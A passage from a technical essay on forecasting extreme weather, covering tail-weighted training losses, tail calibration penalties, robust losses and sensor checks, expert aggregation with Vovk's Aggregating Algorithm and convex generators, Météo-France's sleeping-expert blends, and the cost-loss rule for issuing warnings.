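In the example of the five towns, a weight of 3 on the flooded town and 1 on the others raises the forecast for each town from 20 mm to

(0.2 × 3 × 100) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43 mm

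With a weight of 10, the forecast for each town becomes 71 mm, and with a weight of 800 it becomes 99.5 mm. The model would then forecast almost 500 mm over the five towns when only 100 mm will fall. This weight always raises the forecast, unlike a convex generator, which lowers a forecast of likely heavy rain. As a result, the forecasts are too wet on average.

*Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses a mild version of this weighting in HRRRCast. HRRRCast is an AI model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that imitates HRRR, the agency's physics-based model for storms over the continental United States. More than 90% of the training samples contain only weak events, so minimizing ordinary squared error mostly trains the model to predict weak events well.

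They weight only rainfall and radar reflectivity, which measures how strongly a storm returns a radar signal. The weight follows an S-shaped curve from about 1 for common values to 3 for the rarest, with most of the rise between 4 and 10 standard deviations from normal. For reflectivity, the rise begins at about 20 dBZ, roughly where thunderstorms start to show.

The researchers chose this curve by experimenting on a version of the model with a 6 km grid. Weighting improved forecasts of strong echoes and heavy rain, especially after the first few hours. A maximum of 3 generally worked best for reflectivity. Raising it to 5 made little difference for rain but distorted the overall distribution of reflectivity. The researchers had first preferred an uncapped curve, but it produced unrealistically strong storms. Some systems for forecasting the next few hours use weights of up to 800.

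The effect of a weight of 3 depends on how the model represents rain. Because rainfall is so skewed, Carpenter and colleagues replace each amount x with ln(1 + x) before training. If one forecast is 50 mm when 100 mm falls and another is 5 mm when 10 mm falls, the first squared error is 100 times the second in millimetres, but only about 1.3 times the second after the transformation. The logarithm therefore reduces the weight on heavy rain far more than the S-shaped curve increases it.

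In seven months of live forecasts, the average of HRRRCast's ensemble beat HRRR for radar echoes of up to 40 dBZ, while a single HRRRCast forecast was slightly worse than HRRR at that strength. Neither model could correctly locate echoes of 45 dBZ. The live version also had a finer grid and three times as many years of training data, so the evidence for the weighting itself comes from the 6 km experiments.

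### A correction that lost the extremes

Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) had a less encouraging result in *TailWeather*. TailWeather is a global dataset that marks where and when the weather was extreme by local standards, and gives each case an intensity score. The researchers trained a small network to adjust the temperature and wind forecasts of FourCastNet, an AI model released in 2022, and left FourCastNet itself unchanged. In training, they gave errors more weight in places and on days with higher intensity scores.

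The correction cut the root mean square error of wind forecasts seven days ahead by 30–55%, but it worsened the detection of extremes at every lead time, for every hazard and in both test years. The detection score (1 for a perfect forecast) fell most for extreme wind one day ahead, by 0.45.

Extra weight on extremes can make a model worse at detecting them, as an invented example shows. On ten days the wind reaches 20 m/s, and a service counts anything above 18 m/s as extreme. The original forecasts are 20 m/s on five of those days and 5 m/s on the other five. The corrected forecasts are 15 m/s on all ten, so they detect none of the extremes.

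| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 10.6 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Extremes detected | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Every day in the table is extreme, so giving extreme days more weight wouldn't change which set of forecasts has the lower error. Squared error falls as a forecast gets closer to 20, but the forecast counts as a detection only if it crosses 18.

Liu and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish the mechanism, and smoothing of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If a forecast varies as much as the real wind and has no systematic error, shrinking it towards the average by the best amount multiplies its root mean square error by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome. Unless r is negative, which would make the forecast worse than guessing, this reduces the error by at most 29%. Cuts of 30–55% suggest that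 FourCastNet's forecasts had other large errors by day seven, such as a steady drift, and that the correction removed them.

The researchers compared corrected forecasts with uncorrected ones. To find out whether the weights helped or hurt, they would also need to train the same correction without the weights. The result is still a good reason to test detection separately, because the correction looks successful when judged by wind error alone.

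### Weighting the tail of a probability forecast

A model that forecasts a whole distribution can show a 20% chance of 100 mm in each of the five towns, and doesn't have to compromise on one amount. Developers often train such models with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold. To emphasise the tail, we can give the thresholds above some level t more weight:

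loss = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome y is z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The weight w(z) is 1 below t and 1 + γ above it, so with γ = 5 the thresholds above t count six times as much as those below it.

The weight depends on the threshold, not the outcome. The question "will the wind exceed 20 m/s?" counts six times as much whether the day turns out calm or stormy. Multiplying a Brier score by a fixed number doesn't change which probability minimises it, so the honest distribution still has the lowest expected loss. Weighting cases by severity doesn't preserve this property, and it leads the model to overstate the probability, as does putting extra weight on misses.

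If a model could represent any distribution and had unlimited data, tail weighting would change nothing. It matters because real models are limited. Many, for example, describe wind speed with a bell curve cut off at zero. If no curve of that shape fits both ordinary days and storms, the weights determine where the fit is poor.

### Penalising poor calibration in the tail

Another option is to add a penalty when the forecasts are badly calibrated for extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, calculate it in four steps:

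1. Count the cases in which the outcome exceeded t, and divide by the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t. Call this ratio O. It should be 1.
2. For each case above t, take the part of the forecast distribution above t and find the share of it that lies below the actual outcome. If the severity forecasts are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
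3. Sort the m shares from smallest to largest and multiply each by O.
4. Compare the results with 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. The penalty is the average gap.

Suppose four storms exceed t and have the ideal shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the stated probabilities add up to 4, O is 1 and the penalty is zero. If they add up to 2, the model forecast half as many storms as occurred, so O is 2, the gaps are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the penalty is 0.625.

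The first step is essential. When the researchers penalised only errors in severity, the forecasts got much worse by every other measure, because nothing kept the model from predicting extremes too often or too rarely.

They tested both methods on forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 weather stations, using data from the UK Met Office. They trained on 21 months of data and tested on the next 15. They counted winds above 12.5 m/s as extreme, which made up about 2.5% of the training observations. They used a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that produces samples of possible winds. The table shows how results with γ = 5 compare with training without any emphasis on the tail. Positive numbers are improvements.

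| Model | Method | Overall accuracy | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | Tail weighting | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Statistical model | Penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Neural network | Tail weighting | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Neural network | Penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Generative network | Tail weighting | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |
| Generative network | Penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |

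The −187% is large because the statistical model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, its overall calibration worsened less than its tail calibration improved. Still, the penalty made forecasts of common winds less reliable in all three models. Tail weighting reduced accuracy very little and improved tail calibration by nearly half each time, so it is the better method to try first. But the same value of γ doesn't mean the same strength in the two methods, so the table doesn't show which is better in general.

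The researchers also trained each network 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 100 versions had almost the same overall accuracy, but their tail calibration varied widely. Someone who trains one network and checks only its average score could easily end up with a version that is badly wrong about storms. Both methods reduced the variation in tail calibration.

A wind of 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) rarely does serious damage. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study stronger winds but didn't have enough data.

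### What heavy weights do to the sample

Weighting makes the fit depend more on the few extremes in the training data, but it doesn't add more examples of them. We can calculate how much information this loses.

Suppose we estimate something by a weighted average of n independent observations, each with the same variance s². The variance of the weighted average is

s² × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

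A plain average of m observations has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be just as precise:

m = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 990 ordinary cases of weight 1 and 10 extremes of weight 100, the weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990. The effective sample size is 1,990² / 100,990, or about 39, so the random error is about five times as large as with equal weights.

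| Weight on each extreme | Extremes' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 963 |
| 10 | 9% | 597 |
| 100 | 50% | 39 |
| 800 | 89% | 13 |

By this measure, capping the weight at 3, as HRRRCast does, loses almost none of the sample, while a weight of 800 leaves little more than the ten extremes.

The formula is only a guide for a large model, whose parameters aren't simple averages. It can also be too optimistic, because a single storm covers thousands of grid points that are far from independent, so ten million extreme data points may come from a few hundred storms. More data helps more than a larger weight. Carpenter and colleagues extended their archive from three years to nine. Wessel and colleagues sorted their 124 stations into four groups and fitted the statistical model to each group, so that the fit for each station also used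 storms from similar places.

### When one error decides the fit

We choose the maximum weight for severe outcomes, but applying a convex generator to the loss puts no limit on how heavily an error can count. This causes problems when very large errors are not rare enough.

Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x falls off like x^(−a). With a = 3, errors above 2x are an eighth as common as errors above x. If we group the errors into bands of 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on, each band has an eighth as many errors as the one before. But if we raise the errors to the power k before averaging, each error counts 2ᵏ times as much as one in the band before.

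- With k = 2, each band adds half as much to the average as the one before, so the total settles down.
- With k = 3, every band adds the same amount, and there is no end to the bands, so the average is infinite.
- With k = 4, each band adds twice as much as the one before.

For any a, the mean of the k-th power is

∫ k xᵏ⁻¹ P(error > x) dx

For large x the integrand behaves like xᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵃ, so the integral is finite only if k is less than a. The exponential generator is worse because its mean is infinite for any positive t, whatever a is.

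Any real record has a finite average, but if the underlying mean is infinite, that average never stabilises, because it jumps whenever a new largest error occurs. With a = 3 and 1,000 errors, the largest typically makes up about 0.7% of the total when k = 1, 4% when k = 2, and 30% when k = 4. A finite mean can also be hard to estimate. The usual rule that random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size requires a finite variance, which means 2k must be less than a. With a = 3, even squared error (k = 2) doesn't meet this condition.

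This matters more because the largest error doesn't always come from a real event. Suppose a forecaster's temperature forecasts are exactly right on 99 days, but on the hundredth a broken thermometer makes the forecast seem 40 degrees too cold. We then fit a single correction to add to every forecast.

| Loss | Correction |
|---|---|
| Size of the error (k = 1) | 0 degrees |
| Squared error (k = 2) | 0.4 degrees |
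| Fourth power (k = 4) | 7.1 degrees |

With the fourth power, one bad reading makes all future forecasts 7 degrees too warm.

Methods from robust statistics, which are designed to work even when some of the data are wrong, therefore give large errors less weight. A common choice is the Huber loss, which is ½e² for errors up to a limit d and d|e| − ½d² beyond it. It behaves like squared error on ordinary days and like absolute error on extreme ones, which caps the influence of any single case on the fit. With d = 3 degrees, the correction in the example is only 0.03 degrees.

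The argument for a robust loss, which gives large errors less weight, is strong when those errors mostly come from faulty data and the goal is to describe typical conditions. But using one for a warning service would train the model to treat real disasters as noise.

### Telling a bad sensor from a real catastrophe

Whether to discard a large error or give it more weight depends on what caused it. A faulty reading should be removed and a real disaster kept, so we have to check the observations before weighting the errors. The check should not use the forecast, because discarding observations that are far from what the model predicted would delete the model's worst misses.

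| Evidence | Suggests a faulty sensor | Suggests a real event |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before and after | One isolated spike, or the same value for hours | A rise and fall over several readings |
| Nearby stations | Normal, though such weather usually covers a wide area | Smaller departures in the same direction |
| Other instruments at the station | Extreme wind with steady air pressure | Pressure and wind direction change too |
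| Radar, satellites, river levels | No sign of the event | Agreement |
| The station's history | Similar spikes on calm days | Few past faults |

No single check is enough. A tornado can destroy one street while stations a few kilometres away record nothing unusual. Damage reports can confirm an event, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Liu and colleagues compared their extremes with EM-DAT, an international database of disasters, and found heat records in Paraguay, Zambia, Burkina Faso and Yemen with no matching entry. For 39% of the world's land, the database had too few reports of any of their five hazards for a local comparison.

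Disasters also break instruments. If a flood sweeps away a river gauge, the highest water level is missing from the record, and treating the gap as an ordinary missing value makes the flood look smaller than it was. Including an estimate from high-water marks, with a wide margin of error, is better than leaving the peak out.

Automatic cleaning can do harm as well. Carpenter and colleagues found spurious vertical wind speeds in their training data and sensibly replaced them with values from one-hour forecasts. To prevent unphysical drift, they also stop HRRRCast from going beyond the highest and lowest values in its training data while it runs. The model can still forecast local records, because the limits come from the whole data set, but it can't forecast a value more extreme than any it was trained on.

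Some observations will stay doubtful. Developers can test how much these matter by training the model twice, once with them and once without. If its forecasts of severe weather hardly change, developers can settle later whether the observations are correct. If the forecasts change a lot, the model's handling of disasters depends on a handful of readings, and the weighting is too strong for the data.

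## Combining several forecasters when large errors matter most

A weather service usually works with several models. Other organisations built some of them, so the service can't retrain them all to give more weight to errors in storm forecasts, but it can decide how much to rely on each model. Researchers call this problem prediction with expert advice, where an expert is any source of forecasts, human or model.

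Each day, every expert gives a forecast. A program called the learner receives these forecasts and gives one of its own. Then the outcome becomes known, and the learner and the experts each get a loss. The theory guarantees low regret, which means that the learner's total loss will be little higher than that of whichever expert turns out to have been best. It can't guarantee that the learner's losses will be small, because it assumes nothing about the weather or how the experts make their forecasts, and all the experts might be poor.

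### The three steps of the Aggregating Algorithm

Vladimir Vovk proposed one of the main methods, the Aggregating Algorithm, in 1990. If there are n experts, each starts with a weight of 1/n. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues set out the algorithm in three steps:

1. Update the weights. Once the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η determines how quickly the weights react.
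2. Mix the forecasts. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. For each possible outcome of the next day, work out the loss every expert would have if it occurred, and combine these losses into one number:

   m(outcome) = −(1/η) ln(w₁ exp(−η × loss₁) + … + wₙ exp(−η × lossₙ))

3. Substitute a permitted forecast. The mix is a list of losses, one for each outcome, and there may be no forecast with exactly those losses. The learner therefore gives a forecast whose loss is no higher than m, whichever outcome occurs.

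Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one gives a storm a 10% chance while the other gives it 40%. With the log loss and η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability that an expert gave to the outcome, so the mix is −ln(0.25) = 1.39 for a storm and −ln(0.75) = 0.29 for a calm day. A forecast of 25% has exactly these losses, so the third step needs no further calculation. If the storm comes, the weights become 20% and 80%. This update is Bayes' rule, with each weight treated as the probability that the expert is right.

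With the Brier score and η = 2, the mix for the same two experts is 0.536 for a storm and 0.079 for a calm day. Any forecast between 26.8% and 28.2% keeps the loss within the mix in both cases. The simple average of 25% doesn't, because its loss if the storm comes is 0.5625, which is above 0.536.

### How a convex generator changes the weights

To adapt the algorithm to a generator u, Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues replace the loss with u(loss) in all three steps. After each outcome, an expert's weight is now multiplied by

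exp(−η u(loss))

The table compares the plain sum, u(x) = x, with squares, u(x) = x², at η = 1. The second column shows what each loss means if it is a log loss.

| Loss | Probability given to what happened | Factor under the sum | Factor under squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Suppose experts X and Y start with equal weights. On the first day, X has a loss of 0.1 and Y has a loss of 0.3. On the second day, X has a loss of 2 and Y again has a loss of 0.3.

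| | X's share under the sum | X's share under squares |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After the first day | 55% | 52% |
| After the second day | 18% | 2% |

Squaring the losses makes the penalty for X's disaster much larger but gives X little credit for its better forecast on the first day. If X then went back to losses of 0.1 and Y stayed at 0.3, X would catch up with Y after 8 days if the losses were simply added, and after 48 if they were squared first. A service that uses squared losses is therefore slow to give more weight to a model that is slightly better than the others on ordinary days.

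Squaring a loss increases it if it is above 1 and reduces it if it is below 1. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so squaring it reduces the penalties at the same learning rate. Squaring still makes large losses count for more relative to small ones, but the service needs a higher learning rate for the weights to adjust at a similar speed.

A convex generator also rewards experts who report probabilities different from the ones they believe, so the weights move towards those experts. In the earlier example, one forecaster always gave a storm a 1% chance, which was correct, and the other always gave 18%. After the 1,000 days, the plain Brier score with η = 1 leaves practically all the weight on the first forecaster, while the squared Brier score leaves 98% of it on the second.

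### The regret bound

To derive the bound, we track the experts' total weight W without the rescaling in step 2. W starts at 1 and shrinks every day. Each day, the mix m for the outcome that occurs is −(1/η) times the logarithm of the fraction of W that remains after that day. Summing m over all days therefore gives −(1/η) ln W, where W is the final total.

The final total can't be smaller than the final weight of any one expert, which is (1/n) exp(−η × that expert's total loss). So

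sum of m ≤ expert's total loss + ln(n)/η

In step 3, the learner chose forecasts whose loss never exceeds m, so the same bound applies to its total loss. The allowance ln(n)/η doesn't depend on the number of days.

The argument works for any loss, as long as step 3 is possible. We can therefore use u(loss) as the loss, which Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call a change of variables:

sum of u(learner's losses) ≤ sum of u(expert's losses) + ln(n)/η

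Applying u⁻¹ to both sides turns this into a bound on the quasi-sum S:

S(learner) ≤ u⁻¹(u(S(expert)) + ln(n)/η)

With nine experts and η = 1, the learner's plain sum of log losses is never more than ln(9), or 2.20, above the best expert's, whether the record covers ten days or ten thousand. A single forecast that gave 11% probability to what happened has a loss of 2.20. Doubling the number of experts to 18 raises the limit only to 2.89.

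Under squares, the bound for nine experts is

S(learner) ≤ √(S(expert)² + 2.20/η)

If η = 1 and the best expert's quasi-sum is 10, the learner's is at most 10.11. The excess of 0.11 is much smaller than 2.20 only because u⁻¹ compresses large totals. Before we apply u⁻¹, the allowance is 2.20 in both cases.

### When the bound holds

A loss is mixable if some learning rate makes step 3 possible whatever the experts forecast and however they are weighted. The higher this rate can be, the smaller the allowance.

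Mixability depends on how strongly the loss curves. For a forecast p of an event with two outcomes, let ℓ₀(p) be the loss if it doesn't happen and ℓ₁(p) the loss if it does. For smooth losses, the highest permitted η is the lowest value, over all p, of

(ℓ₀′ℓ₁″ − ℓ₀″ℓ₁′) / (ℓ₀′ℓ₁′(ℓ₁′ − ℓ₀′))

where one dash means the slope and two dashes the curvature. For the log loss this is 1 for every p.

| Loss | Highest η | Allowance for nine experts |
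|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 2.20 |
| Brier score | 2 | 1.10 |
| Squared Brier score | 9 | 0.24 |
| Distance between forecast and outcome | none | none |
| Squared log loss, forecasts from 1% to 99% | 0.24 | 9.1 |
| Squared log loss, any forecast | none | none |

(Each allowance is in the units of its own loss, so the rows can't be compared with one another.)

The generator can therefore create or destroy mixability. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues note that the distance between forecast and outcome isn't mixable, but a suitable generator turns it into the log loss, which is mixable. Of the two standard scores, the Brier score keeps the full guarantee when squared, but the log loss loses it unless the experts avoid extreme probabilities.

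Step 3 can fail, for example, with the squared log loss and η = 1. Suppose an expert with 99% of the weight gives a storm a 99% chance, and an expert with the other 1% gives it a 50% chance. To keep its loss within the mix, the learner has to give calm weather at least a 10.5% chance if the day turns out calm, but at most 6.1% if it turns out stormy, so no single forecast works for both outcomes.

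In such cases, the learner can choose the forecast that exceeds the mix by the smallest factor in the worst case. Here it gives the storm 92.9%, and its squared log loss is at most 1.38 times the mix. If a factor c is enough for every possible mix, a weaker bound holds:

sum of u(learner's losses) ≤ c × sum of u(expert's losses) + c ln(n)/η

The excess now grows as the best expert's losses add up over the record. If c were 1.38 and the best expert's squared losses totaled 100, the bound would allow the learner 138 plus about 3. For the squared log loss, even this bound can fail to give any guarantee, because no finite c covers every mix if experts may state probabilities as close to 0% or 100% as they like.

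Vovk proved in 1995 that no other method can guarantee better values of c and the allowance against every possible set of experts and outcomes, and Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues extend his proof to quasi-sums. They add that when c is above 1, simpler methods can still end up with lower losses. One of these is the exponentially weighted average, which updates the weights in the same way but then just takes the weighted average of the forecasts. If the loss is convex in the forecast and never exceeds M, its regret after T days is at most

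M √(T ln(n)/2)

With nine experts and M = 1, the bound on total regret is 10.5 after 100 days and 105 after 10,000, so the bound per day falls from 0.105 to 0.0105. A convex generator also weakens this guarantee, because it raises M. If temperature errors can reach 15 degrees, M is 15 for absolute error but 225 for squared error.

Squared temperature errors are mixable as long as the temperatures stay within known limits a and b. The highest permitted rate is then 2/(b − a)², a result of Vovk's restated in *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023). For temperatures between −10 and 30 degrees, the rate is 0.00125 and the allowance for nine experts is 1,758 squared degrees. Over 1,000 days, that averages 1.8 squared degrees a day, which is a weak guarantee when good forecasts have errors of about a degree.

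The learning rate η has units, as does the strength of the tilted loss. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (2019) gives the conversion rule, which is to divide the permitted rate by any constant that multiplies the loss. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes squared errors 3.24 times as large, so η must be divided by 3.24.

### If every expert misses the storm

A learner can have low regret and still fail to forecast a disaster. Suppose all nine experts give a storm a 1% chance and it comes. With the log loss, the learner also gives it 1%, whatever the weights. Its loss is 4.61, the same as each expert's, so its regret for that day is zero. A convex generator makes no difference here, because no expert made a better forecast that could be given more weight.

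The bound also compares the learner with the expert who did best over the whole record, and that expert may not be the best at forecasting storms. An expert who recognises storms but exaggerates the risk on quiet days can have a poor total score, and the weights then remove that expert before the next storm.

A service can protect itself against the first problem by adding experts who forecast more extreme weather, because doubling the number of experts adds only ln(2)/η to the allowance, or 0.69 at η = 1. But an extreme forecast helps only if it has some weight on the day it turns out to be right.

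### The Zugspitze experiment

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues tested their version of the algorithm on daily records from Germany's weather agency, the DWD. Their main results are for the Zugspitze, the country's highest mountain, and they repeated the experiment for Potsdam, Putbus and Weissenburg-Emetzheim. After removing days with missing values, they had more than 8,000 days of data for each station.

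They sorted the days into four kinds of weather:

| | Up to 2 mm of rain or snow | More than 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 hours of sunshine | Sunny | Unsettled |
| Up to 4 hours of sunshine | Cloudy | Rainy or snowy |

The experts were nine standard classifiers, including logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and nearest neighbours. They estimated the probability of each kind of weather from the date and the day's air pressure, humidity and temperatures. The researchers trained them on the first 80% of the days and combined their forecasts on the rest (1,678 days for the Zugspitze). They used the log loss with five aggregation rules.

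| Rule | Generator u(x) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Power 0.5 | √x | 2 |
| Plain sum | x | 1 |
| Power 2 | x² | 0.5 |
| Power 10 | x¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| Focal | (1 − e^(−x))² x | 1 |

They report the results as histograms of the learner's daily losses. With the square root and the plain sum, many forecasts had a loss close to zero, but some had a high loss. With power 2, few forecasts had a high loss, and many had a small loss that could have been smaller. This pattern was strongest with power 10, and the focal rule gave results much like those of power 2. As the researchers had expected, a convex generator removed some of the worst forecasts, but the learner also gave up many excellent ones.

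Two mechanisms could produce this pattern, and one is the way the weights are updated. With power 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, an expert keeps 99.9% of its weight after a log loss of 1, 36% after a loss of 2, and practically none after a loss of 3, which corresponds to a forecast that gave a 5% probability to what happened. One bad day is therefore enough to remove an expert, unless the others have equally bad days.

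The other mechanism is shading in the mixing and substitution steps. In the example, the weighted average of the 99% and 50% experts gives the storm 98.5%, but the learner gave it 92.9% under squares. With the same weights, shading alone lowers the largest possible loss and raises the typical one. The researchers could have separated the two mechanisms by combining the weights from one rule with the mixing step from another. If shading provides most of the protection against large losses, a service could get the same protection by shading a single forecaster's forecasts, and would have the same problem with calibration.

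The experiment is also a weak test of whether the method helps with disasters. The classifiers identify each day's kind of weather from that day's measurements, so they don't forecast anything. A day with 3 mm of rain is in the same class as a day with 100 mm, and none of the four classes represents a storm or flood that a service would warn about. The worst mistakes in the histograms are therefore confident misjudgements about ordinary sunshine and rain.

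Some losses were infinite, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems with probabilities close to zero. They cut the histograms off at 3.4, showed the infinite losses as separate bars where necessary, and left these losses out of the averages for the other three stations. But we should judge a method designed to avoid very bad forecasts partly on how many infinite losses it produces.

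The learning rates also differed between the rules. The researchers chose them somewhat arbitrarily and report that they had little effect on the histograms. They acknowledge that their choices don't guarantee mixability. They point out that the weaker bound still applies, but with power 2 and experts who can state probabilities close to zero, that bound may give no useful guarantee.

They call the study explorative and say that firmer conclusions would need far more experiments. Although each rule has a different objective, a service that knows the cost of each kind of mistake could still compare the five sets of forecasts by total cost. The histograms aren't enough for this comparison, because they show how large the losses were but not which weather the learner misjudged.

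### Temperature forecasts in France

Météo-France, the French national weather service, has combined temperature forecasts in this way in its daily operations for several years. A study there, *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026), compared four methods on real forecasts and measured large errors directly. It covered 33 weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023, with lead times between 6 and 84 hours.

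Six of the 11 experts were the forecasts of three physics-based models, each in its original form and after a statistical correction. The other five came from a corrected ensemble, and each gave the temperature that the day had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of staying below. By design, the 10% forecast is too cold on most days and the 90% forecast is too warm.

All four methods used squared error and produced a weighted average of the experts' forecasts. One was the exponentially weighted average. The other three, Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), MLprod and MLpol, adapt the learning rate to each expert. BOA also compares each expert's loss with the weighted average loss of the group. The table includes two benchmarks, the best single expert and the best fixed blend, chosen separately for each station and lead time. Nobody could have used these benchmarks at the time, because choosing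 them requires knowing the whole record in advance.

| Method | Root mean square error | Error exceeded by 5% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.41°C | 2.90°C |
| Best single expert | 1.37°C | 2.8°C |
| MLpol | 1.38°C | 2.8°C |
| MLprod | 1.31°C | 2.66°C |
| Exponentially weighted average | 1.27°C | 2.58°C |
| BOA | 1.26°C | 2.57°C |
| Best fixed blend | 1.23°C | 2.5°C |

Three of the four methods did better than the best single expert, which the regret bounds don't promise. For squared error, the reason is an identity:

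squared error of the blend = weighted average of the experts' squared errors − weighted variance of their forecasts

If two experts with equal weights forecast 10 and 14 degrees and the temperature is 13, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The blended forecast is 12 degrees, and its squared error is 1, which equals the average of 5 minus the variance of the two forecasts, 4. More disagreement between experts therefore lowers the blend's squared error, as long as the experts' average squared error doesn't rise.

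The exponentially weighted average did better than MLprod and MLpol, although those two have more refined regret bounds. The bounds cover the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecasts fail. Pfitzner and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic for temperature, and they conclude that a service has to test the methods on its own data.

#### An expert that is usually wrong

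A weighted average of forecasts always lies between the coldest and the warmest of them. In Chamonix, in the French Alps, the models' forecasts were too warm for about ten days in December 2021. Only the 10% and 30% forecasts stayed close to the observations, so no weighted average could have been right without them.

Including the two forecasters wasn't enough. Both had predicted temperatures that were too low on most earlier days, so BOA had reduced their weights almost to zero, and the cold spell was too short for the weights to recover.

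Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, dealt with this by letting some experts "sleep". The 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% forecasts normally have no influence. A second model, made of boosted decision trees, predicts the error that BOA will make without them:

- If it expects BOA to be at least 0.5°C too warm, it wakes the 10% and 30% forecasts.
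- If it expects BOA to be at least 0.5°C too cold, it wakes the 70% and 90% forecasts.
- Otherwise all four stay asleep.

While an expert sleeps, the program records the blend's forecast as the expert's, so the two have the same loss. The expert is therefore judged only on the days when it is awake, and it loses no weight for ordinary days on which its forecast would have been wrong.

The trees use information that a human forecaster might look at in the morning, such as how far the experts disagree and how well they predicted the day's first temperature reading. Météo-France blends forecasts four times a day for more than 2,500 stations and 32 lead times, which is too many for people to make these decisions by hand. The program retrains the trees before every forecast, giving more weight to past cases with large errors so that the trees learn to recognise such cases.

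| | BOA | BOA with sleeping experts | Best fixed blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 1.24°C | 1.21°C | 1.23°C |
| Error exceeded by 5% of forecasts | 2.53°C | 2.46°C | 2.50°C |

Sleeping experts improved both measures and brought the forecasts for the cold spell in Chamonix much closer to the observed temperatures. Overall, they did slightly better than the best fixed blend, which is possible because their blend can change from day to day.

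But the gains are small. The large-error threshold fell by 0.07°C, while the thermometers at nearly all the stations are uncertain by 0.5°C. Of the 594 combinations of station and lead time, 36% showed a statistically significant improvement in root mean square error, but only 6%, or about 35, showed one in large errors. Forecasts for the night improved more than those for the day, and forecasts for 27 hours ahead improved most.

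The researchers chose the 0.5°C threshold and the trees' settings using data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the period they tested. A service starting in 2020 wouldn't have had those data. This probably matters little, since many settings performed almost equally well. A more serious limitation is that they measured large errors by value at risk, the error that 5% of forecasts exceed, which would be the same if the very worst errors had doubled. Errors of 2.5°C are also far from catastrophic.

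#### Weighting past errors or predicting the next one

The French study and the Zugspitze experiment use different methods to avoid large errors. A convex generator changes how much large past errors count against an expert, while sleeping experts change which experts have influence today. In a hypothetical 100-day record, an ordinary model is wrong by 1 degree on 95 days and by 8 degrees on five unexpectedly cold days. A cold-biased forecast is wrong by 3 degrees on the 95 days and by 1 degree on the other five.

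| Forecast used | Average error | Root mean square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model every day | 1.35 | 2.04 | 8 |
| Cold-biased forecast every day | 2.90 | 2.93 | 3 |
| Cold-biased forecast on the five cold days only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Cold-biased forecast on two of the cold days and, by mistake, on ten others | 1.41 | 1.92 | 8 |

The ordinary model scores better than the cold-biased forecast on squared error, but worse when errors are raised to the fourth power. Using the fourth power would therefore move the weights towards the cold-biased forecast. The largest error would fall from 8 degrees to 3, but the forecasts would be 3 degrees too cold on nearly every day of the year.

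Switching between the two is far better if the service can tell in advance which days will be cold. The last row is closer to what happened in France. The trees scored 0.23 on a scale where random guesses get 0 and perfect predictions get 1, so the improvement was modest. A service that has some warning signs of its own large errors should therefore try to use them before it strengthens the generator. The generator is more useful when some experts are prone to very large errors and others aren't, and the data don't show when the next such error will come.

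## Deciding when to issue a warning

A flood service may be justified in warning people about a flood that has only a 2% chance of happening if missing a flood would do far more harm than warning unnecessarily. The service can account for that difference in harm when it decides whether to warn, so the forecaster doesn't need to exaggerate the probability.

### The cost-loss rule

Allan Murphy analysed this kind of decision in a 1977 paper. Richardson later used the same model to study how the benefit of a forecast varies between users. In the version ECMWF published, a decision-maker either acts or does nothing. Acting costs C, whatever the weather. Doing nothing costs L if the event happens.

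| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | C | C |
| Don't warn | L | 0 |

L includes only the loss that a warning would prevent. Damage that would happen anyway, such as flooded fields, adds the same amount to both rows and so can't affect the choice.

If the probability of the event is p, the expected cost is C with a warning and pL without one. The warning is worth issuing when C is less than pL, or

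p > C/L

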